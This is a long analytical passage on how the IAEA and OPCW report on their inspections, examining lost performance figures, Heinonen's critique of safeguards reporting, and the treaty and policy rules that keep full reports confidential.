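Readers can still calculate coverage from the annual report, and it has fallen. Between 2018 and 2024, industry inspections dropped from 241 to 200, and the inspector days spent on them dropped from 3,053 to 2,223. But readers can no longer work out how many plants have never been inspected, or whether one region gets fewer inspections than its share of the industry would suggest.

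Back-to-back inspections, in which a team visits two sites on one trip, saved the OPCW over €432,000 in travel costs in 2018. The five states that had not agreed to them were Azerbaijan, Georgia, Pakistan, Russia and Viet Nam. Publishing their names put some pressure on them without revealing any trade secrets.

### "A State Party"

One of the eight states that have declared chemical weapons to the OPCW has kept its name out of the organisation's public reports. The annual report for 2024 names the other seven (Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria and the United States) and calls this one only "a State Party". According to a footnote, the state asked for its name to be treated as highly protected information.

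The same wording appears in the summaries for 2017 and 2018. By the end of 2017 the unnamed state had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, and inspectors had verified this. Its weapons are included in the worldwide total of about 72,304 tonnes. The public therefore knows that the country declared and destroyed chemical weapons, but has not been officially told which country it was.

Arms control researchers have long identified the unnamed state as South Korea. The South Korean government has not confirmed this, and the OPCW still does not name the country.

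The secrecy shows how much control an inspected state has over what the OPCW publishes. A government can keep even the fact that it once had chemical weapons out of the public record, long after the weapons are gone and after outsiders have worked it out. Since the weapons are gone, the secrecy does little harm to the public's understanding of the total.

### Who decides whether a state has complied

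Under the Convention, an inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If inspectors are left with uncertainties, the Director-General asks the state to clarify them. If the state cannot, the Director-General informs the Executive Council, which decides what to do. Inspectors recorded no such uncertainties at industrial sites in 2024.

A case from Ukraine shows this division of labour. In autumn 2024, Ukraine gave a visiting OPCW team a grenade shell and two soil samples that Ukraine had collected after an incident near the front line. Two laboratories found CS, a tear gas that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. The Secretariat published the full report at Ukraine's request, but its account of the case in the annual report does not mention who used the gas. The US government had already accused Russia of using riot control agents in Ukraine in May 2024.

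Sudan is a more recent example. In May 2025 the United States announced its finding that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024. In June, Mauritania, Chad and Benin used a procedure in the Convention to ask Sudan for clarification through the Council. Sudan replied, and the Council passed the reply to its members and the three governments. In July the Council noted the requests and the reply and decided to keep the matter under review. The Council did not include Sudan's answer in its published report or state there whether it believed the answer.

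The Secretariat reports more on Syria, where member states have given it special mandates that have no equivalent for most countries. In 2024 the Director-General concluded that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete". A separate investigation team that member states set up in 2018 to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria found reasonable grounds to believe that the Islamic State had used sulfur mustard in the town of Marea in 2015. The Council also receives monthly reports on Syria.

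Some governments fill part of the gap with their own reports. When the US Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required a yearly report to Congress on whether other countries were complying. In recent editions, the State Department has judged Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria to be in breach. It argues, for example, that Iran never declared chemical weapons it supplied to Libya in the 1980s. The OPCW's public reports contain no comparable finding about Iran.

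The American report therefore answers a question that the OPCW leaves open, but it is one government's view of other countries, several of which are its rivals. It is based partly on intelligence that readers cannot check, and the accused governments reject it.

The British report to Parliament is almost the opposite, since in it a government reports on itself. It gives the British public some of the national detail missing from the OPCW's worldwide totals. If many countries published such reports, outsiders could work out much of what the OPCW withholds about routine inspections, though they would still lack the inspectors' account of what went wrong.

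## Can a reader tell from the reports whether the inspectors did their job?

In its full report for 2000, the IAEA told its member states that inspectors had fully reached their main goal at six of nine enrichment plants. By the report for 2014, it had stopped giving such figures. The OPCW publishes a score for its inspections, but the score for 2018 was perfect, so it does little to help readers judge the work.

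### A former head of safeguards objects

Olli Heinonen ran the IAEA's safeguards department from 2005 to 2010. In his 2017 conference paper, *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, he compared the SIRs for 2000, 2010 and 2015 and concluded that the report had gone from "a performance-oriented dossier to an output document". He argued that governments were learning more about money and less about whether inspectors had reached the goals the Agency set for them.

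Heinonen argued that readers could no longer see how the Agency's conclusions rested on its work in the field, though he did not claim that the conclusions were wrong. He also found it increasingly hard to tell how much the problems the Agency listed each year affected those conclusions.

He is not neutral. He was in charge for about half of the period between 2000 and 2010, when the first cuts to the report came. By 2017 he worked for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that had opposed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. But his argument rests mainly on tables, and anyone with copies of the full reports can check many of the numbers in them.

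### The two inspection goals

The inspectors' goal at each facility had two components. The *quantity* component covered the work they needed to do before the Agency could conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity of material over an accounting period, usually a year. The *timeliness* component covered the checks they needed to make during the year to notice a sudden diversion soon after it happened.

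A significant quantity is roughly enough material for a nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains the chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium.

An invented case shows why the Agency needs both components. Inspectors measure every item in a plutonium store once a year, in January. If the state removes 10 kg in February, the inspectors will find the loss the following January, so their work is good enough on quantity. But by then the state will have had eleven months to build a weapon.

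The Agency graded each component in three steps, using its Safeguards Criteria, uniform rules on what inspectors should check at each kind of facility.

| Result | Quantity | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|
| Full attainment | Inspectors met all the criteria for every category of material at the facility | Inspectors made the required checks for every category of material, and kept to the time limits for taking inventory and resolving anomalies |
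| Partial attainment | They met the criteria that cover the most likely ways of diverting material | They made the checks in more than 70% of the intervals in which the facility held a significant quantity, and overran neither time limit by more than 30% |
| Non-attainment | They left out any of the checks on those most likely ways | They made the checks in less than 70% of the intervals, or overran a time limit by more than 30% |

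If a plant needed monthly checks, nine in a year would count as partial attainment (75%) and eight as non-attainment (67%).

The Agency gave more weight to quantity when it drew its conclusions. A missed goal was not evidence of diversion. When a goal was missed, the Secretariat confirmed the result, looked for the cause, asked the state to correct the problem where necessary, and judged whether the missed goal mattered for the conclusion. It also used missed goals to decide where it needed tougher instruments or new methods.

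### From 2000 to 2015 in numbers

These are the results for 2000 as Heinonen reproduced them. Each cell gives the number of facilities with full, partial and no attainment, in that order.

| Type of facility | Number | Quantity | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 182 | 158 / 15 / 11 | 155 / 13 / 4 |
| Reprocessing plants | 4 | 3 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 1 |
| Enrichment plants | 9 | 6 / 0 / 3 | 8 / 0 / 1 |
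| Conversion and fuel fabrication plants | 38 | 34 / 2 / 2 | 38 / 0 / 0 |
| Other facilities | 119 | 109 / 6 / 4 | 105 / 7 / 7 |

The row for power reactors contains two errors. Its quantity figures add up to 184 reactors instead of 182. The percentages Heinonen printed beside them (86%, 8% and 6%) would fit if the total were 184, or if inspectors had fully attained the goal at 156 reactors instead of 158. The timeliness figures add up to only 172. The 4 among them is almost certainly a misprint for 14, because Heinonen printed "8%" next to it and 8% of 182 is between 14 and 15. The second error matters more because it leaves out ten reactors at which inspectors did not check often enough.

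If the first error is corrected either way and the 4 is changed to 14, inspectors fully attained each component at about 88% of facilities. They missed the quantity goal altogether at 21 facilities, or 6%. Three of the 21 were enrichment plants, which can produce material for weapons. A government that saw this could ask what had gone wrong there. In the report, the Agency also analysed the reasons for each failure, without naming the facility or the country.

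The report for 2000 gave separate results for "direct-use" material, which can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Inspectors fully attained the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities that held such material. Fifty-eight of the 276 held it in unirradiated form, which is easier to handle and quicker to turn into a weapon. Inspectors fully attained the goal at 93% of those 58 facilities and partly attained it at another 2%, so they missed it at about three.

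By 2010 the Agency had reduced all this to one result for each type of facility, the number with "objectives met". It no longer separated quantity from timeliness, reported partial attainment, gave results for direct-use material or explained each failure. It did divide the results into four groups of states according to their agreements and conclusions. Together, Heinonen's four tables give these totals:

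| Type of facility, 2010 | Under safeguards | Evaluated | Objectives met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 225 | 194 | 178 (92%) |
| Reprocessing plants | 11 | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Enrichment plants | 16 | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication plants | 59 | 52 | 41 (79%) |
| Other facilities | 335 | 235 | 218 (93%) |
| Total | 646 | 503 | 455 (90%) |

The difference between the 88% for 2000 and the 90% for 2010 does not show that inspectors improved. The 2010 percentages leave out the 143 facilities that the Agency did not evaluate that year, and they don't show whether "objectives met" required full or only partial attainment.

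Even so, a government could learn something from the 2010 figures. In the largest group, where the Agency had drawn the broader conclusion and reduced its routine checks, inspectors met their objectives at only 23 of 31 conversion and fuel fabrication plants, or 74%. These plants handle nuclear material as powder, gas or liquid, so inspectors have to measure it rather than just count items, and small losses are easier to hide than at a reactor. Governments therefore had reason to ask about the eight plants where inspectors did not meet their objectives.

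For 2015, Heinonen found no attainment figures at all.

### What the full reports confirm

He was right about 2015. The tables in the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016) list, for different groups of states, the number of facilities of each type under safeguards, the number inspected, the number of inspections and the person-days these took, but not the number of objectives met.

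Heinonen put 2015 inspection work at enrichment plants in the largest group at 567 person-days, but the Agency's figure is 326. The 567 is the figure in the next column, for separate storage facilities. The error does not affect his argument.

The Agency had dropped the attainment figures before 2015. They are already missing from the equivalent tables in the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015), so they disappeared at some point after the report for 2010. The plants with the weakest results in 2010 show what readers lost:

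| Conversion and fuel fabrication plants in the largest group of states | 2010 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under safeguards | 37 | 35 | 39 |
| Evaluated (2010) or inspected (2014 and 2015) | 31 | 28 | 29 |
| Inspections | 127 | 144 | 139 |
| Person-days of inspection | 877 | 888 | 924 |
| Objectives met | 23 | Not given | Not given |

Inspectors made 12 more inspections at these plants in 2015 than in 2010 and spent 47 more person-days on them. A reader can't tell from these increases whether the Agency had dealt with the problem, because the table would look the same if the number of plants where inspectors fell short had dropped from eight to two or risen to fifteen.

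The missing figures also make it hard to check the Agency's claims about its own performance. In the public part of its report for 2014, the IAEA stated that it was applying safeguards "more effectively" while spending 6% fewer days in the field than five years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards had grown by 12%. The Agency cited better equipment and more analysis at headquarters, which could explain how it safeguarded more material with fewer days in the field. Attainment figures would have been the obvious evidence, but even the member states did not get them.

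In both years the Agency warned, in the same words, that it could miss its technical objectives because of delays in resolving questions with a state. It did not say how often this had happened.

Over the same years, the IAEA became more exact about the failings of states. For 2014 it reported continuing problems with visas and with the approval of inspectors, but did not give the number of states involved. A year later it reported problems with approval in about a quarter of states and with visas in a tenth. By 2018 it reported that a quarter of states had no safeguards authority or responsive contact, and that the authorities in another quarter did not respond satisfactorily to its requests. These numbers help governments understand the obstacles inspectors face, but do not show how many checks the inspectors failed to complete as a result.

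The results for each group of states in the report for 2018 are again mostly measures of output. For the largest group, the IAEA listed 1,482 inspections, 8,875 days in the field and an estimated cost of €78.1 million. The report for 2019 has no attainment figures either.

The IAEA published some performance measures in these years, but it did not use the same ones consistently. For 2014, it reported that its cameras, monitoring systems and electronic seals had beaten a target of 150 months between failures. For 2015, it reported that they had beaten a target of 99% availability. Because the measures differ, readers cannot tell whether the equipment was more or less reliable in 2015 than in 2014.

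The figures for environmental samples are more puzzling. For 2015, the IAEA gave the median time from collection to evaluation report as 62 days, down from 65. Yet the figure for 2019 was 139 days, supposedly after eight years of improvement. Unless the delay had more than doubled, the IAEA must have measured different things in the two years.

### The case for dropping the scores

The Secretariat has a serious reason for reporting differently, because it changed how it plans inspections. Under the Safeguards Criteria, plants of the same type received broadly the same checks in every country. Under the newer "State-level approach", the Agency considers the country as a whole. Its analysts work out how that state could plausibly obtain material for a weapon, a step called acquisition path analysis. They then set technical objectives for particular sites or groups of sites, choose the checks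 that would meet them, and write a plan for each year.

In 2014 the IAEA was using such approaches for 53 states and Taiwan. By the end of 2018 it had developed them for 130 states, which held 97% of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements. The IAEA estimated that integrated safeguards, the reduced inspection routine that follows the broader conclusion, saved about 2,000 person-days of inspection in 2014.

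A score for each facility is harder to interpret under this system. Suppose two countries have identical fuel plants. One has no way to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and the Agency plans a single surprise visit to its plant. The other can do both, so the Agency plans a visit every month. If inspectors complete both plans, each plant scores 100%, but the Agency knows far more about the second, so an average of the two scores would mean very little.

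Other evidence can also make up for a missed check. In 2014 the Agency postponed its inventory check at a small research reactor in Damascus because of the war. It still concluded, from information provided by Syria and other sources, that Syria's declared material remained in peaceful activities. The reactor held little nuclear material, so the conclusion may well have been reasonable, but a table of scores would have shown only a failure.

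These are good reasons to change the measure, but they do not explain why the Agency stopped reporting any. Counting was evidently still possible under integrated safeguards. In 2010 the Agency was already applying them in the largest group of states, and it reported that inspectors had met their objectives at 323 of the 352 facilities it evaluated there.

The Agency also dropped the figures for states where it had not yet changed its approach, even though they would have meant the same there as before. In 2014 it still based inspections on the old Safeguards Criteria in 12 states where it had drawn the broader conclusion but had not introduced integrated safeguards. Those states had 38 facilities, including nuclear plants in South Africa and Kazakhstan.

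Heinonen answered that the guidelines for integrated safeguards still required inspectors to meet minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, at each facility and for the state as a whole. If so, the Secretariat had the results and chose not to report them. The Agency's description of its planning partly supports him. In its reports for 2014 and 2015, it explained that it set technical objectives for specific locations and defined the checks needed to meet them. It could therefore count how many objectives its inspectors met.

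Along with the count, readers would need to know how demanding the plans were and whether they had changed, because an agency that grades itself against its own plans can improve its grade by planning less. The Secretariat could explain this in a few paragraphs. The report for 2014 had more than 80 pages, and the explanation would add little to a report of that length.

Confidentiality is a weak objection to publishing figures by type of facility. In 2000 the Agency reported the totals and the reasons for each failure without identifying anyone. Where only one country has a certain type of plant, the Agency could combine its figures with those for another type.

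At the Board and the General Conference in 2013, member states pressed the Secretariat to explain the new approach. The IAEA then held six technical meetings in the first seven months of 2014 and a seventh in August. Afterwards it sent the Board a supplementary document on topics including performance management and how it drew conclusions, and the Board took note of it. The attainment figures were still missing from the next two annual reports.

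### Reviews inside the Secretariat

Secretariat staff evaluate each state every year, and others in the department review each evaluation before the Agency settles its conclusion. The Agency reported that it completed and reviewed evaluations for all 180 states in 2014 and all 181 in 2015. This shows that the reviews took place, but a useful account would also include how often reviewers disagreed with an evaluation, sent it back or changed its conclusion.

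The report for 2014 came closer to measuring quality. Reviewers examined the results of about 230 verification activities and found no significant concerns in more than 90% of them, which leaves as many as 22 with a possible problem. The Agency made about 2,800 inspections, design checks and visits under additional protocols that year, so if it counted activities in the same way, the reviewers looked at roughly one in twelve. The Agency did not explain how they chose the sample. A random sample would be much better evidence about the rest of the work than a selection of difficult or easy cases.

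The IAEA left this figure out of its report for 2015 but still gave the number of "condition reports", the forms on which staff record possible faults and safety incidents. These rose from 60 in 2014 to 120 in 2015, while the number closed during the year rose only from 36 to 40. Perhaps more went wrong in 2015, or perhaps staff became more willing to report problems, which would be a good sign. The total also mixes faults in verification with radiation and industrial safety incidents, so it is a poor guide to the inspectors' work.

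The reviewers may also lack independence. Until 2015, the Section for Effectiveness Evaluation carried out much of this oversight. That year the Agency renamed the section, made it responsible for monitoring performance and managing internal audits, and moved overall responsibility for the quality system to the office of the Deputy Director General for Safeguards. This probably gave the reviewers more influence within the department, but it also meant that they answered to the head of the department whose work they reviewed. A government reading the SIR received that department's summary of the reviewers' findings.

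Outside experts have a limited role. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation gives technical advice to the Director General. In 2014 its members discussed both the SIR and a new project on performance indicators. Such a group can criticise the Secretariat frankly in private, but member states cannot use its advice to check the department's account unless the Director General passes it on.

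The department reported in 2015 that it had developed a way to use performance indicators more effectively. It also introduced indicators for each stage of handling environmental samples. So managers were preparing to measure more of their own performance internally in the same years that the report included less information about it.

### The OPCW's perfect score

In its public summary for 2018, the OPCW stated that its inspectors had met the inspection aims at every inspection. This appears at first to be the performance measure that the IAEA no longer provides.

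The meaning of the OPCW's statement depends on the aims of the inspections. Under the Convention, inspectors at industrial sites must verify that activities match the state's declaration, and in particular that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. At Schedule 2 sites, they must also check the declared amounts and look for diversion to prohibited purposes. The statement therefore indicates that the teams had enough access and considered their work complete.

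It shows much less about how thorough the work was. The OPCW did not publish a scale like the IAEA's old one, with thresholds for full and partial success. It counted industry inspections as successes even when inspectors needed further information, as they did in three out of four. That may be right, since a missing detail in a declaration does not necessarily stop a team from checking a plant. But a reader cannot tell how bad an inspection had to be for the OPCW to count it as a failure.

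A score of 100% also covers only the inspections that took place, so the 95% of industrial sites that the OPCW did not visit in 2018 could not lower it.

The OPCW's Programme Performance reports, including the one for 2024, compare the year's work with the objectives and targets in the programme and budget that member states approved. This helps readers catch missed deadlines or inspections that the OPCW planned but did not carry out. But if member states fund fewer inspections, the Secretariat can meet its target while inspecting a smaller share of the industry.

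The OPCW's best published evidence of performance is about laboratories. The OPCW regularly sends them test samples to which it has added chemicals relevant to the Convention, sometimes with others meant to make the task harder. The laboratories do not know what is in the samples and have 15 days to analyse them and report. A laboratory that identifies everything correctly gets an A. Missing a chemical lowers the grade, and a laboratory that reports a relevant chemical that was not there fails. To qualify for analysing real samples from inspections, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its three most recent tests.

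This is much stronger evidence than a statement that all aims were met, because the organisers know the right answer and the participants can fail. The test also penalises laboratories both for missing a nerve agent, which could let a violator escape, and for reporting one that isn't there, which could set off a false accusation.

The tests cover only the laboratories' work, however. They do not show whether inspectors would choose the right plant, take a sample from the right pipe or notice that someone had altered the records. The laboratories belong to member states or other institutions, not the inspectorate. The laboratories also know when they are being tested, so they can assign their best people.

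The IAEA monitors laboratories as well. It recorded the results in 89 performance evaluation reports in 2014 and another 89 in 2015. Member states learned from the SIR how many reports there were, but not how the laboratories had performed.

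## Which rules keep the full reports restricted, and how strong are the reasons?

The nuclear and chemical agreements require inspectors to protect what they learn inside a country, but they don't require anyone to keep a whole annual report from the public. The IAEA's Board chose to restrict the SIR and could release much more of it without changing any treaty. The OPCW's member states have similar freedom with the VIR. The reasons for secrecy are strong for a plant's process data and weak for most figures about the inspectors' own work.

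### What the IAEA has promised each state

The central rule is paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA must "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It may not publish any information it obtains while applying safeguards, or pass it to any state, organisation or person.

There are two exceptions. The Agency may give specific information about a state to the Board, and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as its safeguards duties require. It may also publish summarised information on nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. A state can therefore veto publication of its plutonium total, but it cannot stop the Agency from giving that figure to the Board.

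IAEA (2026) reprints older safeguards rules with a similar ban. Staff who learn a secret through safeguards may tell only the Director General and colleagues the Director General has authorised. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information, subject to their responsibilities to the Agency.

The additional protocol gave inspectors wider access, and states wanted more protection in return. Article 15 of the model protocol commits the IAEA to a "stringent regime" for confidential information. The Board approves this regime and reviews it periodically. In a 1997 statement that the Acronym Institute reproduced, the IAEA acknowledged that some of the new measures might be sensitive and said it was updating its secrecy rules.

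It is less clear how much of the SIR these promises cover. Paragraph 5 applies to information that the Agency has "obtained", which clearly includes an operator's measurements. But the share of facilities at which inspectors met their goals is a fact about the Agency's own work, and no state supplied it. On a strict reading, this figure might still count as obtained, because the Agency knows it only from visiting those facilities. In practice, governments do not read the paragraph that strictly. If they did, the Agency could hardly circulate the SIR at all, because paragraph 5 allows it to give specific information to the Board, whereas the SIR, with its inspection counts for each country, goes to every member state.

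### The Board's rule on its own documents

In March 1996 the Board decided to open its documents to the public two years after issue, but it explicitly excluded the SIR and documents on its closed sessions. It confirmed the decision in 2009. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, described this history in *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2016), a statement to the Board.

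The Secretariat itself had suggested the exception in a proposal of February 1996. McIntosh and Burr published extracts from it in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*. The Secretariat pointed out that the labels on restricted documents had "never been defined" and that readers interpreted them differently. It proposed opening most documents but not the SIR, and letting the Board open an excepted document later if the grounds for restricting it had disappeared. The Board's final decision may differ from the proposal, but the Board can revise its decisions either way.

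For years the Agency hardly applied even the general rule. In March 2015, Weichselbraun's *Increasing Transparency at the IAEA Archives* reported that Board records were still closed in Vienna, although researchers could read copies of many of them in the British and American national archives. A year later the Agency had opened most of the records up to 2000, according to the Australian mission, but it was still more than a decade behind the two-year rule.

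The archives have since become easier to use. Under the IAEA's *Official information on access and services*, members of the public may consult unclassified records after 20 years, down from 30 in 2015, and newer ones if the Director General approves. Researchers can also ask the Agency to declassify records they find in its online catalogue. But these rules do not automatically open an SIR, however old it is.

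The Board can release reports quickly. In early March 2015, it released a report on Iran dated 19 February, after a member state asked for it during the Board's meeting. Such reports describe one country's nuclear programme in much more detail than the SIR does, so sensitive contents cannot be the only reason the SIR stays restricted. But Iran was a special case because the Security Council had passed resolutions on its nuclear programme. Governments may not accept the same openness about countries that nobody suspects.

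### What the OPCW's members have agreed

The OPCW's basic confidentiality rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it designates it as such. The Director-General can also treat information as confidential if disclosing it could damage a state or the working of the Convention.

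The same annex requires the Secretariat to routinely give all parties the data they need to be sure that others are complying, including "general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification activities". The OPCW's members therefore have a treaty right to learn how effective verification is, which the Secretariat presumably fulfils through the VIR. Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model agreement gives governments no comparable right.

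The annex gives the public no such right. The OPCW may publish general information on how states are implementing the Convention, in line with decisions of the Conference or the Executive Council. It may also publish any information if the state concerned expressly consents. It may release classified information only through procedures that the Conference has approved.

Those procedures are in the confidentiality policy, which the Conference adopted in 1997 and last revised in OPCW (2017). The policy has three levels of classification:

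| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm the interests of a state or company, or the Convention's effectiveness or credibility | General reports on the results and effectiveness of verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports, inspection plans, the inspection goals for a particular plant |
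| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Process diagrams, site photographs, sample results, lists of customers |

A state chooses which of the three classification levels applies to the information it provides, including its declarations. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit, and the Secretariat needs the state's written consent to lower or remove it. Even then, the OPCW must approve publication separately.

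The policy gives general reports on effectiveness as an example of the lowest classification level, but the VIR for 2018 apparently carried the highest. This is probably because the VIR mixes information of differing sensitivity. Whoever writes a new document must consider how sensitive the information in it is, and one highly protected item, such as the real name of "A State Party", could raise the classification of a long report. If that is the reason, the Secretariat could move the sensitive items to an annex and give the rest a lower classification.

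The policy is stricter than the Convention in one respect. The Convention's ban on publication covers information that the OPCW has "obtained". The Conference extended the ban to information "obtained or generated", which includes the Secretariat's assessments of its own work. The Director-General may still release general information that does not relate to a particular state, if the Conference has approved that type of information. The policy suggests "summary information about the overall verification programme" as one such type. A worldwide count of inspections that failed to meet their aims would seem to qualify.

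The staff rules also encourage caution. An employee who discloses information without authority breaches confidentiality, regardless of motive or harm. Managers must pay specific attention to each inspector's confidentiality record when they evaluate performance. There is no matching penalty for withholding harmless information, so a careful official has an incentive to classify too much.

### What the governing bodies could change

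Some of these restrictions protect individual states, and the governing bodies cannot simply remove them. They imposed others themselves.

| Restriction | Where it comes from | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| No publication of summarised data on a state's nuclear material | The state's safeguards agreement | The Board, if the state agrees |
| No release of the full SIR | The Board's 1996 decision | The Board, for anything the safeguards agreements do not protect |
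| No publication of what a state tells the OPCW in confidence | The Convention | The state concerned |
| No publication of the OPCW Secretariat's own figures without clearance | The OPCW's confidentiality policy | The Conference |
| High classification of the VIR | Apparently the Secretariat, under that policy | The Director-General, with the consent of any state whose information requires it |

The SIR's cost and inspection tables for each state are close to the kind of information that paragraph 5 protects, and a government could plausibly object to their release. It would be much harder to find a treaty obstacle to publishing how long the laboratories take to evaluate samples, or the number of states where inspectors had trouble getting visas. Those figures remain restricted because the Board's decision covers the whole report.

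### Trade secrets and the security of sites

Companies have good reason to fear losing trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a chemical plant's process diagram or customer list, and could estimate how efficient a nuclear fuel plant is from the amount of material lost in processing. Inspectors need some of this information to check a declaration, but other governments rarely need it to judge the inspectors, and the public needs it even less.

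Totals can also reveal secrets if they cover too few companies. If a country has only one producer of a chemical, the national total is that company's output. If there are two, each can subtract its own output from the total and learn the other's. With three or more, no company can do this alone, although if there are exactly three, two could share their figures and work out the third's. An inspectorate can avoid this by publishing a total only when it covers enough companies, or by combining figures from several countries.

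None of this applies to a count of late declarations. An inspectorate could report, for example, that 18 states missed a deadline and how late their declarations were on average, without revealing any company's secrets.

Site security is also a good reason to withhold particular facts. Thieves or saboteurs could use the exact location of a plutonium store, the date of a shipment or a plan of the building. The model additional protocol lets a state request "managed access", under which inspectors agree to limits that protect such details but still let them answer the question they came with.

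The annual number of inspections is much less sensitive. In a country with a single research reactor, the SIR's tables show whether inspectors visited it that year. But the state and the operator guard the material that inspectors check, so a thief who learned that no inspector had come in 2019 would learn nothing about the locks, the guards or the alarm.

### Information that could help a weapons maker

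Verification can expose knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, such as how an enrichment plant works or the conditions under which a dangerous chemical forms. McIntosh and Burr, who criticise the IAEA's secrecy, accept that sensitive nuclear material sometimes requires confidentiality. But the SIR's figures on costs, delays and inspections have little to do with knowledge of how to make weapons.

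Information about weaknesses in the inspections is a harder case. Henry Sokolski, who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, told McIntosh and Burr that he had once seen a non-public report on how often surveillance cameras in one country were out of order. That information would be useful to a government planning to divert material, and also to its neighbours, who rely on the cameras for some of their security. The host government may well know about many of the failures already, so secrecy may mainly keep the yearly figure from everyone else.

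Restricted circulation is a poor way to hide weaknesses from a potential violator. Safeguards are meant to catch violations by states, and the SIR goes to every IAEA member state, including Iran. The restriction does keep the report from armed groups and from North Korea, which left the Agency in 1994. But the governments best placed to exploit a weakness are those with nuclear plants, and they can read the report even though their citizens cannot.

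A better argument for hiding poor results is that uncertainty can deter violations. Suppose a government believes that inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a violation, when the true figure is 40%. If the inspectorate published the true figure, the government might decide to risk a violation.

However, the same secrecy would mislead the neighbours, who would feel safer than they were and see no reason to pay for better inspections. It would also fail if the violator worked out the odds from experience, as a government that hosts inspectors every year might. The OPCW does not seem to rely on this kind of bluff, since it reported in its public summary for 2018 that inspectors had reached only 4% of the plants in the largest category that year.

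Inspection plans deserve more protection than results, because a plant that knew the date of its next random inspection, or exactly what the inspectors would check, could prepare for it. The OPCW's policy puts inspection plans and plant-specific goals at the middle level of confidentiality, and there is a good case for keeping them even from other member states until the inspection is over. Last year's results are less useful to a violator, especially once the inspectorate has repaired its equipment and changed its plans. The Board's usual two-year delay would remove much of the remaining risk.

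### Confidentiality as the price of access

Governments defend confidentiality mainly as part of a bargain in which they open their plants and inspectors keep what they learn private. The OPCW's policy begins with the argument that inspections can be credible only if states accept some intrusion, and that states need credible reassurance that the OPCW will protect what they reveal.

The argument is strongest where cooperation is voluntary. No state has to sign an additional protocol, and 45 states with comprehensive agreements had none in force at the end of 2024. If the Agency embarrassed a government that had volunteered extra information, others might volunteer less. The damage would be hard to measure, because a government that withholds information is unlikely to say so.

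The argument is weaker where cooperation is a legal duty. A state with a comprehensive agreement must allow inspectors to verify its declared material even if it dislikes what the SIR contains. Under the OPCW's policy, a state may classify its information but may not use confidentiality to conceal non-compliance.

Publishing the number of late declarations reveals nothing that a government could reasonably call secret. Naming the states responsible might embarrass officials, but it wouldn't reveal a trade secret. The best reason not to name them is that quiet persuasion may work better. In its summary for 2018, the OPCW complained that missing and late declarations still made its work harder, but credited "sustained engagement" with the states concerned for significant recent improvements.

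The IAEA took the other approach with outdated small quantities protocols, publishing the names of the states that kept them. Some of those states have since changed or given up their protocols. Neither case settles the question, because nobody knows how the same governments would have responded to the opposite approach.

Naming states that refuse access needs more care than naming those that file paperwork late. The IAEA made progress during 2019 with all three states that had closed off areas, and publishing their names during the talks might have made them less willing to cooperate. But permanent anonymity lets a government obstruct inspectors for years without having to explain itself to its own parliament or press. The Agency could keep names confidential while talks are making progress and publish them if a case is still open after a fixed period. This would give governments time to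 resolve the problem and a reason to do so.

Critics of the present rules generally do not want the inspectorates to publish everything. Heinonen wants the Agency to publish the goal attainment figures again, but he accepts that it must protect confidential information. The promise of confidentiality in return for access is a weak reason to refuse him, because those totals need not reveal what any one state showed the inspectors.

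### Protecting the Secretariat from political pressure

Officials may also fear that governments will use safeguards information for political ends. In *The Politics of Safeguards*, a 2015 panel discussion, the Russian nuclear policy expert Anton Khlopkov suggested that Russia objected to the State-level approach partly because of the IAEA's 2011 report on Iran. He suspected that some governments had supplied intelligence for that report selectively, and thought Russia feared that other governments would use a technical agency to put pressure on a country.

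Public conclusions can put pressure on the Secretariat as well. An audience member asked whether the broader conclusion had become so valuable to governments that the Agency would never dare withdraw it. Rockwood replied that the Agency has to decide afresh each year, and worried that states might come to feel entitled to the conclusion. Libya and Ukraine have since lost it, so the Agency can still make an unwelcome decision despite the publicity.

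There is a stronger case for keeping internal debates secret than for keeping the results secret. Analysts should be able to argue about a country without their drafts appearing in the press or its ambassador contacting them. The OPCW's policy allows the Secretariat to restrict information about its internal decisions if disclosure might make it less effective. That is a good reason to protect drafts and analysts' names, but a weak reason to withhold the number of conclusions that reviewers changed in a year.

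The governments most likely to pressure the Secretariat already receive the full reports. Publication might even help the staff resist that pressure. If a government privately asked them to soften a finding, they could answer that outside experts would notice the change.

Some people with experience of the IAEA told McIntosh and Burr that officials worried outsiders would misunderstand technical information. The worry is reasonable. In 2000, inspectors missed their quantity goal at 21 facilities. A missed goal is not evidence of diversion, but a newspaper could have reported that the IAEA had lost track of bomb material at all 21. An explanation beside the number would prevent some misleading headlines, but not all.

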